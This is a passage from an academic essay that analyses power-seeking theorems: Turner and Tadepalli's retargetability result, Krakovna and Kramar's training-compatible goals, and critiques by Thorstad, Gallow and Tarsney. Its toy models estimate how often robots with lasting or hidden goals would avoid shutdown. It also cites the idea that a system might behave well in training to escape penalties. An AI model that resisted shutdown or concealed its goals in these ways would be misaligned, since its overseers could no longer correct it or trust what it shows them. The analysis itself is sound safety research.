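Turner and Tadepalli reduce the earlier Pac-Man example to three outcomes: death by the ghost on the left, a cherry on the right, and an apple on the right. Suppose their utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table gives the probability of survival under four procedures. The maximiser picks the outcome with the highest utility, and the satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. The random procedure gives each outcome a probability of 1/3, and the fixed one always picks death.

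| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Satisficer | Random | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

The maximiser chooses death in two of the six rows and survival in four. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem explains this ratio without mentioning maximisation.

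### The counting proof

Let A be the smaller set of outcomes (here, death) and B the larger one (the two fruits). Let f(B | θ) be the probability that a procedure picks an outcome in B when its input is θ. In this example θ is the list of utilities, but it could be a reward function for training an agent, or just a number.

A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ that works for every input:

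whenever f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), we have f(A | φθ) < f(B | φθ)

For the maximiser, φ can swap death and the cherry. If death has the highest utility before the swap, the cherry has it afterwards.

As with the swap in the corridor, each input that favours A then has its own partner that favours B, so at least as many inputs in each orbit favour B as favour A.

A single swap guarantees only that survival doesn't lose the vote. To get a ratio of n to one, we need n permutations that meet three conditions:

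1. Each of them turns every input that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The new inputs all belong to the set of inputs under consideration.
3. No two of the permutations ever produce the same new input, even if they start from different ones.

A procedure that meets these conditions is multiply retargetable. Suppose k inputs in an orbit favour A. Each of the n permutations turns them into k inputs that favour B. The third condition ensures that these n batches don't overlap, so at least nk inputs in the orbit favour B. Of the inputs that favour either set, at least n/(n+1) favour B.

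In the Pac-Man table, swapping death with the cherry turns the first two rows into the third and fifth. Swapping death with the apple turns them into the sixth and fourth. These four rows are all different, so the ratio is at least two to one.

The third condition is easy to overlook. An odd procedure might pick death in the second, third and sixth rows and survival in the others. Either swap turns each of its deaths into a survival, but both swaps lead to the same three rows, so death and survival tie at three rows each.

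### Passing the test without being redirectable

The random procedure passes because the definition restricts only inputs that favour A, which here is death, and none of the procedure's inputs do. Permuting the utilities has no effect on the procedure, so nobody can redirect it in the everyday sense. It survives two times in three because two of the three outcomes involve surviving.

The fixed procedure fails because it picks death on all six inputs, so no permutation changes its choice. Ignoring the input is not enough to make a procedure fail, since one that always picks the cherry passes for the same reason as the random one. In another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks death only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the choice to survival, so this procedure passes with n = 5, although the number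 doesn't represent a goal.

The satisficer is certain to survive in two rows and has an even chance in the other four. Those four are ties, which don't count, so two rows favour survival and none favours death, which satisfies the guarantee. (One of the paper's captions gives the share of rows favouring survival as two thirds for every procedure it lists, but for this satisficer it is one third.) If the threshold is 7, only the outcome worth 10 is good enough, and the satisficer behaves like the maximiser. If it is 0, every outcome is good enough, and the satisficer behaves like the random procedure.

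Turner and Tadepalli prove a result for any procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. Such procedures include the maximiser, the satisficer, the random procedure and an agent that always picks the worst outcome. In the table, that agent dies only in the last two rows. The environment must still have the kind of symmetry that the 2021 theorems require, with n copies of the smaller set inside the larger one.

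Averaged over the six rows, the maximiser, the satisficer and the random procedure all survive with probability 2/3. The same is true of any procedure that always picks one of the three outcomes and responds only to their utilities. Each outcome gets each utility equally often across the six rows, so such a procedure picks each outcome a third of the time, and it survives in two of the three.

This reasoning fails if anything besides utility affects the choice. Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced satisficing, had in mind something closer to a search. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of a person who stops looking for an apartment after finding one that is good enough. The order of the options then matters. If Pac-Man considers the ghost first and accepts anything worth at least 3, he dies in four of the six rows. Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer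 avoids this only because it considers all the acceptable outcomes at once and draws one at random.

### A tendency without a pursuer

According to the paper's title, retargetable decision-makers "tend to seek power". Here "tend" refers to how often something happens across inputs, and "seek power" means ending up in the larger set, which Pac-Man can reach only by staying alive. The random procedure and a die both tend to seek power in this sense, though neither wants to survive or chooses survival as a means to anything. The 2021 theorems counted only policies that were optimal for some goal. This paper's theorem drops that requirement, so it covers many more systems, but its conclusion no longer implies that any of them is pursuing a goal.

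Critics have not always noticed this change. Tarsney groups the 2022 theorem with earlier ones that assume an agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, or has been trained to do so. That description fits the 2022 paper's discussion of reinforcement learning, but the general theorem doesn't need this assumption. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, takes the result to show that agents pursue open options and survival, but not power. Even this reading is too strong for the random procedure, which doesn't pursue survival either.

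The tendencies needn't resemble anyone's preferences. Suppose a procedure has three possible inputs and picks outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with these probabilities:

| Input | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| Second | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| Third | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Outcome 1 is more likely than outcome 2 for two of the three inputs, outcome 2 is more likely than outcome 3 for two, and outcome 3 is more likely than outcome 1 for two, so the majorities form a cycle.

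Reaching a randomly chosen outcome can still take skill. Turner and Tadepalli point out that driving to a random destination is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. A driver who draws an address from a hat has to find her way there, and once she sets off, we could fairly say she is pursuing it. But the theorem takes the probabilities of the outcomes as given, so it applies equally to a skilled driver and to a ball that drops into one of three cups.

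### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. Some parts of the analysis are better supported than others.

The simplest part concerns the first move, which can be up, down, left, right or a jump. Let A be "down" and B the other four. Turner and Tadepalli prove that a procedure that picks the action with the highest reward passes with n = 4. They prove the same for a simple learner that spends 100 trials mostly repeating the best action it has found and occasionally trying another. If it explores in a tenth of its trials, it finishes with the best action at least 92% of the time, whichever action that is.

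But suppose every first move except "down" is fatal. The learner then dies under most assignments of rewards to actions. Turner and Tadepalli note that, in the same situation, most reward functions over states favour staying alive. So retargetability can produce a tendency to die or to survive, depending on whether rewards are assigned to the immediate action or to its later consequences. They consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

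The next part gives each possible screen its own reward and considers a player that maximises the reward of the screen at step 1,000. Some screens can appear only after the player leaves the first room. Let n be the number of these divided by the number of other reachable screens, rounded down. Turner and Tadepalli prove that in every orbit, at least n times as many reward functions favour leaving the room as favour staying. They don't count the screens, but argue that n must be large because leaving makes many more combinations of rooms, scores and items possible. That conclusion seems safe for this game.

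People rarely give every screen its own reward, so Turner and Tadepalli also consider rewards that depend only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end. This lowers the guaranteed ratio to three to one. A player who stays in the room can finish with just a key, while one who leaves can finish with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. If the four items have different values, the key is worth the most in 6 of the 24 possible orders. The proof also relies on the claim that most screens on which the player holds nothing can be reached only by leaving the room. The game is the same, but basing rewards on items instead of screens reduces n from a very large number to 3.

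Turner and Tadepalli support their claims about real learning algorithms with arguments, not proofs or new experiments. The basic form of DQN, an influential algorithm from 2015, scores zero on the game. They infer that it never gets the first key. If so, it never receives a reward for any item, so changing the items' values can't change what it learns. It would stay in the first room whatever the input, failing in the same way as the fixed procedure.

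Turner and Tadepalli then imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and bring back a sword. If it stays in the first room, they argue, it must value the key more than the sword, so swapping the two values would send it after the sword. The argument is a little odd, because both items have positive values and the algorithm could finish with both. A learner that reliably found the best result would therefore leave the room for every such input. It would pass because no input would make it stay, like the procedure that always picks the cherry. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that did solve the game, to be even more retargetable.

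### The training process and the trained policy

In this analysis, retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the resulting policy. The training process takes a reward function and produces a policy, or a probability distribution over policies. The policy then acts in the game.

A retargetable training process can produce a policy that is not retargetable. Suppose a company trains a robot to go to the desk, and would have got one that goes to the window if it had rewarded that instead. The training process is retargetable, but the finished robot may still go to the desk whatever anyone asks of it, which would make it as hard to redirect as the fixed procedure. The two kinds of retargetability are easy to confuse. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), for example, describes the 2022 work as being about "policies with retargetable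 cognition" and suggests that a policy that is optimal for many reward functions tends to be retargetable.

We can apply the definition to a finished system if it takes some input of its own, such as an address or a written instruction. But this is a separate claim from one about the training process, and it needs separate evidence. Someone would test the training process by training many robots with different rewards, and the finished robot by giving it many different instructions.

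The distinction also affects what we can predict. Thorstad calls permutations of an agent's values "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has. If we know that Pac-Man is a maximiser with the utilities in the first row, we can predict that he will die without using the other five rows. The other rows matter when we don't know the utilities and have some reason to think the six rows are about equally likely. For a training process, the rows stand for rewards the designers could have chosen. Thorstad objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, so they show at most that designers need some judgement.

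Turner and Tadepalli fill part of this gap with what they call speculation. They suggest that a highly capable trained agent may be optimising goals that it represents internally, and that different rewards would train different goals into it, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If this is right, the tendency would apply to agents that pursue goals. But the support for saying that they pursue goals would come from the speculation about training, since the theorem holds whether or not they do. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the theorem to goals compatible with an agent's training, and explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal.

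### Are useful systems retargetable?

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms will become more retargetable as they become more impressive, because a good algorithm isn't tied to one task. An algorithm that can train agents only to clean rooms is less useful than one that can train them to do whatever its users want. They illustrate the role of ability with *Montezuma's Revenge*. If the only reward is for being in the starting position, any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay there. If we move the reward to the end of the game, only a strong enough algorithm will learn to win.

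This is a good argument that a system has to be able to reach an outcome before anyone can direct it there. It also explains why a tendency might appear only once systems become capable enough. But a system can have the ability and still fail the formal test. Suppose a designer adds a permanent bonus of 7 to the utility of death in the Pac-Man example. The player is as skilled as before, and we can still send him to either fruit by making it valuable enough. Yet he now chooses death in four of the six rows, because he chooses a fruit only when it is worth 10 and death is worth 0. A robot with broad ability and a strong bias towards accepting shutdown would be similar. It could still be very useful, since its owners would ask for the tasks they wanted with enough emphasis to outweigh the bias.

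The converse fails too, because the random procedure passes the test even though it can't be directed toward anything. So a system can have either broad ability or formal retargetability without the other, although the two probably occur together in many systems that people design to take on new tasks.

For a system with broad ability, the theorem also predicts what happens when someone supplies a goal. Suppose the taxi with the navigation device is parked in a cul-de-sac. Most addresses are outside it, so most requests will produce a route out. The device doesn't need to be optimal, and one that often picked poor routes would still direct the driver out for most addresses. But the prediction depends on which addresses people enter. If nobody enters one, the theorem gives no reason to expect the device to do anything.

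## Deciding whether a system pursues goals or only could

The navigation device in the last example could find a route to anywhere, but predicting what would happen to the taxi required knowing whether anyone had entered an address. Similar facts matter for other capable systems. Four questions bring out most of them:

1. Has anything given the system a goal?
2. Does the system select actions for that goal, or only describe them?
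3. Does the goal outlast the task?
4. How close to optimal is the pursuit?

The last two questions make sense only for a system that has a goal and acts on it. Their answers determine which earlier results we can use.

| What we find | Results that apply |
|---|---|
| No goal | The measures of ability: formal power, the power of an imperfect agent, universal intelligence |
| A goal, but the system only describes actions | The same measures, and the retargetability theorem if we apply it to the descriptions |
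| The system acts on a goal that ends with the task | The theorems about most goals, but only until the task ends |
| The system acts optimally on a lasting goal | The 2021 theorems, in environments that pass the three-step check |
| The system acts on a lasting goal by some other rule | The retargetability theorem, if the rule passes its test |

The measures of ability apply in the last three rows too. The theorems about most goals are useful for prediction only when we don't know the goal.

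### What would help and what an agent will do

The questions are necessary because of the gap between Thorstad's Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes a similar distinction using Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown to us. One thesis is that power, technology and resources would probably be valuable for Sia to have, and the other is that it will probably be rational for Sia to pursue them. A billion dollars might help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because the money isn't worth the time it would take to get.

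Thorstad's bank robbery example depended on having other values, but Gallow's examples show that even an agent with a single goal and no scruples might not take useful resources. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk.

People who say that Sia "will be incentivised" to get something may mean that having it would help or that trying to get it would be rational. These two claims are easy to confuse. Gallow calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which a speaker defends the claim that is easier to defend and then relies on the harder one.

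One reply is that a superintelligent agent would find the drawbacks of acquiring power and resources so small that it would pursue them anyway. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming the drawbacks are small means assuming something about its desires. That seems only partly right, because some drawbacks also depend on skill. A faster agent loses fewer minutes by making a detour, whatever it wants. But it also needs less help to deliver the milk, so its skill reduces the benefit of the detour as well as the drawback.

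Gallow assumes in both theses that Sia wants something. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, explains why that matters. On a very widely held view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Whether someone has such a reason to put up an umbrella, for example, depends on whether they want to stay dry. Sharadin also imagines a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. Every agent with goals has a reason to press the button, whatever those goals are, but a system without goals has no reason to, however capable it is.

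Gallow asks why a system couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do those things or anything else. Gallow considers this a fair concern but sets it aside and grants that Sia has desires. Thorstad notes, without pursuing the point, that many arguments assume artificial agents have goals and optimise them, and that this may not be obvious. Tarsney builds the assumption into the mathematics by giving goalless systems a probability of zero. The assumption is reasonable for all three, since they want to know what follows once an agent has goals, but we can't use their results to estimate how likely a given system is to have any.

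### Applying the questions

A system can get a goal from a user's request, its code or its training. An agent that values every outcome equally is a poor model of a system with no goal. If all rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, so under the definitions that Turner and colleagues use, going left at the fork is optimal with probability 1, and so is going right. Tarsney's agents choose at random between equally good options, so an indifferent one would go right half the time. A navigation program waiting for an address isn't choosing between left and right at all, so there is no probability to calculate.

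The difference between selecting actions and describing them affects how we should read what language models write. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older language model from OpenAI, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. In Stuart Russell's version, the machine gives every living person tumours so that it can test drugs faster. GPT-4o listed sensible strategies and rejected infecting everyone. Thorstad uses the exchange to argue that language models are less likely to exploit a badly stated goal.

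This is some evidence that the model can recognise a bad plan. But GPT-4o had no laboratory or patients, and it was describing what an imaginary computer would do. A system built around the same model might act differently with a budget and a deadline. The same caution applies to alarming answers. If a model writes out a plan for seizing a laboratory because someone asked for one, that shows only that it is able to produce such a plan.

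The same model can be on either side of this line, depending on the system it is part of. Tarsney points out that language models aren't particularly agentic on their own, but developers can embed them in larger systems. The user states an objective, the model draws up a plan, and the larger system carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. Whether actions are being selected therefore has to be judged for the whole system. For example, a route planner on its own only describes turns, but it selects them together with a driver who follows it without thinking.

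In the Markov models, a robot whose goal is to be at the desk receives a reward at every step it spends there, so the goal never ends. But many real tasks do end. If the robot instead gets a reward of 1 only when it first arrives at the desk, it still has a reason to go right at the fork, because it can't reach the desk from the bay. (The model can represent this goal if each state also records whether the robot has been to the desk.) Once the robot has arrived, every possible future is worth 0, so this goal gives it no reason to resist being switched off. The theorems don't cover this case, because they count only goals that favour one option over another.

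So a task that ends can give a system a reason to avoid shutdown until the task is done. Fetching milk takes a few minutes, but an instruction to keep a website running has no last step, so a shutdown would interfere with it at any time. A system might also have a goal of its own that carries over from one task to the next, like the taxi driver's aim of earning a living.

Checking that a system gets nearly the best possible results isn't enough to answer the last question. In the corridor with independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, an optimal robot with a randomly drawn goal settles in the best of four places, which is worth 0.8 on average, and it goes to the bay for a quarter of goals. Another robot always checks the bay first. If being off is worth at least 0.5, it switches itself off without considering the other places. Otherwise it goes right and settles in the best place in the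 room. It averages 0.75, about 94% of the optimum, but it switches itself off for half of all goals.

The second robot also fails Turner and Tadepalli's test for retargetable procedures. If all four places are worth at least 0.5, it goes to the bay no matter how we shuffle their rewards. Random mistakes have a smaller effect. An otherwise optimal robot that takes the wrong turn one time in ten avoids shutdown for 70% of goals instead of 75%. To predict what an imperfect system will do, we therefore need to know both what kind of shortcuts it takes and how much value it loses by taking them.

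### Three systems at one fork

Suppose three systems use the same planning program, which finds the best route through the corridor for any reward function. Rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1.

- The idle planner has received no request.
- The task robot carries out whatever its users ask. Nine tasks in ten end in stopping, so the user wants the robot to go into the bay and switch off. The other tasks require it to stay on at the desk, the window or the bench.
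- The random optimiser has a goal drawn from the uniform distribution, and does whatever is best for that goal.

| System | Formal power of the fork | Chance of avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Idle planner | 4/5 | Undefined |
| Task robot | 4/5 | About 1/10 |
| Random optimiser | 4/5 | 3/4 |

Formal power is the same in every row because it depends only on the corridor, the discount rate and the reward distribution. Measuring the power of the imperfect agent wouldn't distinguish the systems either, since they all use a program that finds the best policy for any goal.

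"Undefined" doesn't mean zero, because the idle planner might be connected to a robot whose motors have a default setting for when no route arrives. The robot is certain to end up in the bay if that default is to roll left, and certain not to if it is to roll right. Either way, the engineer who chose the default determined the result, and improving the planner wouldn't change it.

The task robot's figure comes from its users, and it is approximate because the robot may make mistakes. If it misunderstood one task in twenty and turned the wrong way each time, its chance of avoiding shutdown would rise from 0.10 to 0.14. The figure also depends on the remaining tasks requiring the robot to stay on. If some could end in the bay just as well, we would need to know how the robot breaks ties.

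The theorems about most goals still hold for the task robot. Suppose its users divide the remaining tenth of their tasks equally among the desk, the window and the bench. Changing which of the four places is popular gives four mixes of tasks. The robot avoids shutdown with probability 1/10 if the popular place is the bay, and 29/30 if it is any of the others, so the average over the four mixes is 3/4. Someone who knew that one kind of task was popular, but not which, could reasonably predict 3/4, while someone who had read the list of requests should predict 1/10.

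The random optimiser avoids shutdown whenever the best of the four places is in the room, which happens three times in four.

The formal power of the room is also 3/4, but this is a coincidence of uniform rewards. The room's power is the average value of the best of its three places, while the chance of avoiding shutdown is how often that best place is worth more than the bay. When the bay's value is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below any given number in that range is the number itself, so the two calculations give the same answer. If we square every reward, the room's power drops to 3/5, but the chance of avoiding shutdown stays at 3/4 because squaring doesn't change which place is best.

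### Rewards and the goals of trained systems

We stipulated the random optimiser's goal. Developers who train a system choose a reward function, and the 2021 paper treats reward functions as goals. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that a trained system's reward function usually isn't its goal. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever processing led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button if they played no part. The robot may end up wanting to tidy rooms and have little interest in the button.

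By Turner's criterion, a system is a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. The fact that training selects systems that get a lot of reward doesn't establish this preference. If a robot gets its reward only at a certain place, and the only red object is there, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for spreading their genes, but it didn't produce people who care mainly about that.

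Some algorithms do guarantee an optimal policy for the reward function, including value iteration, which Harris used to calculate formal power in mazes. Turner replies that the conditions for such guarantees don't hold in the real world, where a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly without having it predict what its actions will lead to. The restriction matters because a system that learns to predict its own reward, and then plans ahead to get as much of it as possible, does aim at reward.

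Where the argument does apply, developers can't find out a system's goal by reading its reward function. The argument also weakens the link between the theorems and trained systems, because counting reward functions is no longer the same as counting the goals that training would produce. It still allows trained systems to have goals. The robot in Turner's essay, for example, intelligently tries to get rubbish put away. Turner applies instrumental convergence to that goal, and expects the robot to leave the reward button alone because pressing it would change what the robot cares about and less rubbish would get put away.

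Turner doubted maximisation before writing the essay. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner called it "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties we want in an advanced AI system. Turner was picturing a system that surveys the outcomes it could bring about and applies a rule to find the best one.

Turner later became more critical, coming to think that studying optimal policies had been a mistake and that the 2021 paper strongly encourages readers to confuse reward with a trained system's goal. In Turner's view, the 2022 paper does this less and has a better chance of applying to realistic systems. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about decision-makers that care about outcomes, such as one that chooses whichever plan leads to the most diamonds. In that case, the preferences that matter are those the system itself represents and plans with, not the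 reward function its developers used.

That is a much smaller class than the one the 2022 theorem covers, but it is probably the right one for anyone worried about power-seeking. Unlike the random procedure in the Pac-Man example, a system that plans with such preferences might work around an obstacle to survive.

### Will capable systems have goals anyway?

Someone could accept all these distinctions and still think they will rarely matter. One argument for this is Tarsney's economic point that people will build systems that pursue goals because such systems are worth more. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith begins his case for catastrophic risk with two similar premises, that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful agentic systems and there will be strong incentives to do so. Thorstad sets out this case before criticising its later steps.

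These premises look strong. Language agents of the kind Tarsney describes already exist, and they have goals and choose actions to achieve them. The idle planner may be rare, or idle only for a few seconds between requests.

But customers pay to have their own tasks completed, so the incentive is mainly to build systems like the task robot. A system that kept pursuing an aim after its customer asked it to stop would be worth less to that customer. Ongoing tasks are the exception, since a business might well pay for a system that runs a warehouse indefinitely. Such a system would have a lasting reason to stay on unless its instructions or other values outweighed that reason. So the economic argument makes it likely that capable systems will act on goals, but it supports lasting goals only for some kinds of work.

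Another argument is that pursuing goals may be the only way for a system to acquire broad ability. The learning algorithms that play *Montezuma's Revenge* give this some support, since they learn to navigate the game by trying actions and receiving rewards. If Turner and Tadepalli's speculation about internal goals is also right, we might never encounter a highly capable trained system that doesn't pursue goals.

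A taxi driver learns the streets by driving to particular addresses, and she pursues each one at the time. Afterwards she still knows how to get there but has no continuing wish to go. Similarly, practice on many different goals can leave a system able to reach whichever one someone names. A system trained on a single goal is different, because nothing in its training separates the ability from the goal.

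Language models are a further difficulty for the argument because they acquire much of their ability by learning to predict text, which doesn't require them to bring about anything in the world. People with goals wrote most of that text, so a model plausibly has to learn how such people behave in order to predict it. But this shows that the model can represent the pursuit of goals, not that it has a goal of its own. Developers also often train language models further with rewards, and Turner's essay doesn't analyse what happens when reward training starts from a model that has already learned from text.

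Turner's essay may contain the best version of the argument, although Turner doesn't endorse it. Suppose developers train one system on many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets. Training reinforces maze-solving skills only on maze tasks, but it might reinforce thoughts about getting reward on every task, since they could always be useful. The system with the broadest training could then end up with one lasting goal after all. Turner answers that the training selects just as strongly for systems that simply do the tasks.

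Both kinds of system would do well in training, so we couldn't tell from a high score which kind we had. They might behave differently at the fork, when a user asks the robot to go into the bay and switch off. A system whose only goal is to complete its tasks goes left, but one whose goal is to get as much reward as possible over the long run may go right if it predicts more reward from staying on.

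If we don't know which kind of system we have, our prediction has to reflect how common each kind is. Suppose one in five task robots secretly has a lasting goal, drawn at random as the optimiser's was, and the rest do what their users ask. A robot chosen at random then avoids shutdown with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.23. If half of them have such goals, the probability is about 0.43.

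## Moving from most goals to the system actually built

The last estimate gave a robot with a hidden goal a three-in-four chance of avoiding shutdown by assuming that every permutation of the goal was equally likely. The theorems about most goals don't justify that assumption, because they only count permutations. To turn a count into a probability, we need to know how likely each permutation was to become the robot's goal.

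In the corridor, a patient robot with six different rewards prefers the bay under a quarter of the permutations, and each of the three places in the room under another quarter. Suppose that whatever gives the robot its goal is w times as likely to produce any particular goal favouring the bay as any particular goal favouring the room. The robot then avoids shutdown with probability 3/(3 + w). This is 3/4 when w is 1 and falls to 1/10 when w is 27, the same probability as for the task robot whose users wanted it to switch off nine times in ten.

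With n places to settle besides the bay, the probability is n/(n + w). We can find n by studying the environment, as in the theorems, but to find w we have to study how the system gets its goals.

### Values an agent could easily have had

Thorstad raises this problem using an environment from the 2021 paper. The agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right. Each room has an entrance and two places beyond it. The agent can stay in three of these four places, but it must leave the fourth, which is on the left, after each visit. Thorstad assigns values to the eight states and then swaps two of them.

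| | Off | Start | Left room (entrance, two places) | Right room (entrance, two places) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 3 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Shut down |
| "Off" swapped with a place on the right | 1 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 3 | Go right |
| "Off" swapped with a place on the left | 2 | 0 | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Go left |

There are 1,680 ways to assign these eight numbers to the states. If the agent cares only about the long run, shutdown is the only best choice in 321 of them, and at least one room is strictly better than shutdown in 1,210. But an agent with the values in the first row shuts down regardless of the other rows.

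Thorstad thinks the count is most naturally a claim about luck. On this reading, slightly different design or training could easily have given the agent other values, so if we train many such agents, many of them will avoid shutdown. Thorstad answers with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Someone might say that with different parents, genes and upbringing, he could easily have had the reverse values. Some people may have those values, but Thorstad denies that this shows he came close to having them.

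Adding more crimes doesn't help the objection. If Thorstad could also blackmail or murder her, at values of −150 and −500, then some crime would be the best choice in 18 of the 24 permutations, up from half with two options. But listing more crimes doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to have become a criminal. The longer list raises n in the formula, but it also raises w, because the same small chance of bad values is now spread over more permutations.

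This is convincing when applied to Thorstad himself, because we know a good deal about how people acquire values. Whether it carries over to artificial agents depends on how well their training works. Thorstad concedes that the claim about luck is hard to assess in the 2021 model, which leaves out training. But he argues that a superintelligent agent could conclude that shutting down was better than disempowering humanity, even if its training data and capacity for moral learning were far from perfect.

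### What ignorance supports

Tarsney treats permutations alike for a different reason, which is that we may know nothing about an agent's final goals, and applies the same reasoning to attitudes towards power itself. An agent might dislike power-seeking in itself, but if we know nothing about its goals, we should think it just as likely to enjoy seeking power.

Tarsney connects this to real systems through two claims that people who worry about AI often make. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which says that a system's intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. The second is that it is hard to be confident, before deploying an agent, that training has given it the goals we wanted. Together they suggest that we shouldn't be extremely confident that an agent lacks a tendency that most goals would give it. This conclusion is modest, but it may be enough given the stakes.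 Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents will have anything like random goals, and is unsure whether aligning them will be hard. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), considers that it might not be very difficult to train power-seeking out of AI systems, since developers can try to remove it, whereas evolution often selected for it in people. He still expects incentives to seek power to show up by default in systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives.

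*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests that training could make matters worse. Suppose a system has broad goals that its developers didn't intend, and predicts that the developers will penalise bad behaviour. It behaves well and receives high reward, which reinforces the goals that led it to behave well. If this happens, good behaviour in training is poor evidence that w is large.

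Not knowing w is different from knowing that it is 1. Someone who thinks w is equally likely to be 1 or 27 should give the robot a 0.425 chance of avoiding shutdown, halfway between 0.75 and 0.10. That is high enough to justify precautions, but too low to say that the robot will probably avoid shutdown. A better reply to Thorstad would identify goals that training leaves open.

### Goals compatible with training

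In the video game CoinRun, developers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end would have led to the same behaviour. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end. Krakovna and Kramar use this example to introduce the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action was best in each state it visited during training. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that a reward function can represent that goal, and that training picks it uniformly at random from this set.

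They then put the agent in a situation it has never met, where one action leads to shutdown with certainty. It also never saw the shutdown state in training. Suppose our robot learned its goal in another building and now arrives at the fork in the corridor. The proof uses a swap, as the earlier ones did:

1. Count the discounted visits the robot could make to the desk, starting from the next step. The total is V = γ/(1−γ), which is greater than 1 if γ is above 1/2. In this model, the robot receives the reward for shutdown only once.
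2. If shutting down is optimal, its reward is at least V times the desk's, so it is larger than the desk's.
3. Swap the two rewards. The robot can now collect the larger reward V times at the desk or the smaller one once in the bay, so shutting down is no longer optimal.
4. The robot saw neither place in training, so the new goal is also compatible with its training.
5. Swapping shutdown with the window or the bench puts the large reward somewhere else, so the three swaps never produce the same goal.

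The robot therefore avoids shutdown for at least three quarters of its training-compatible goals. In general, the share is at least n/(n + 1), where n is the number of places the agent can visit often enough for V to exceed 1. As γ approaches 1, more places qualify and the guaranteed share rises.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and would like future work to relax them. Besides those about the learned goal, they assume finitely many states and actions, a high enough discount rate, no way back from the new situation to any state seen in training, and no negative rewards.

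The ban on negative rewards matters a lot. Suppose the six rewards in the corridor are −1, −2, −3, −4, −5 and −6, and γ is 0.99. A robot that shuts down loses at most 6, because it receives a negative reward only once. A robot that stays on loses more than 100, because it receives one at every step. All 720 permutations therefore favour shutdown. A designer who penalised a robot for each step to make it hurry would be giving it rewards like these. Turner and colleagues' model avoids this problem because a robot that is off keeps receiving the reward for being off.

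The fourth step also requires that the robot couldn't reach the new places during training. If it could, moving a large reward to one of them could have made it worth leaving the route the robot took, and the new goal would no longer fit its behaviour. CoinRun seems to meet this condition, since an agent playing one level can't walk into another.

The least plausible assumption is the uniform draw, and CoinRun is evidence against it. A goal drawn uniformly from the set would attach arbitrary rewards to screens the agent had never seen, so in a new level the agent would probably head for some arbitrary spot. Instead it went to the end of the level, which suggests that training favours simple goals that carry over from one level to the next. If our robot had learned to switch off on request in its first building, such a goal might lead it to do the same in the corridor.

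Thorstad accepts that training can produce goals like the one in CoinRun. In another game, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But Thorstad argues that these are very simple systems, that any current language model could explain why ignoring the chests is a mistake, and that no known case comes close to the misalignment needed for catastrophe. A model that can explain a mistake may still make it, though, as with GPT-4o's answers about curing cancer.

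Krakovna and Kramar make progress on Thorstad's objection by excluding goals that the agent's training has ruled out, but they still rely on counting the goals that remain.

### Randomly drawn desires

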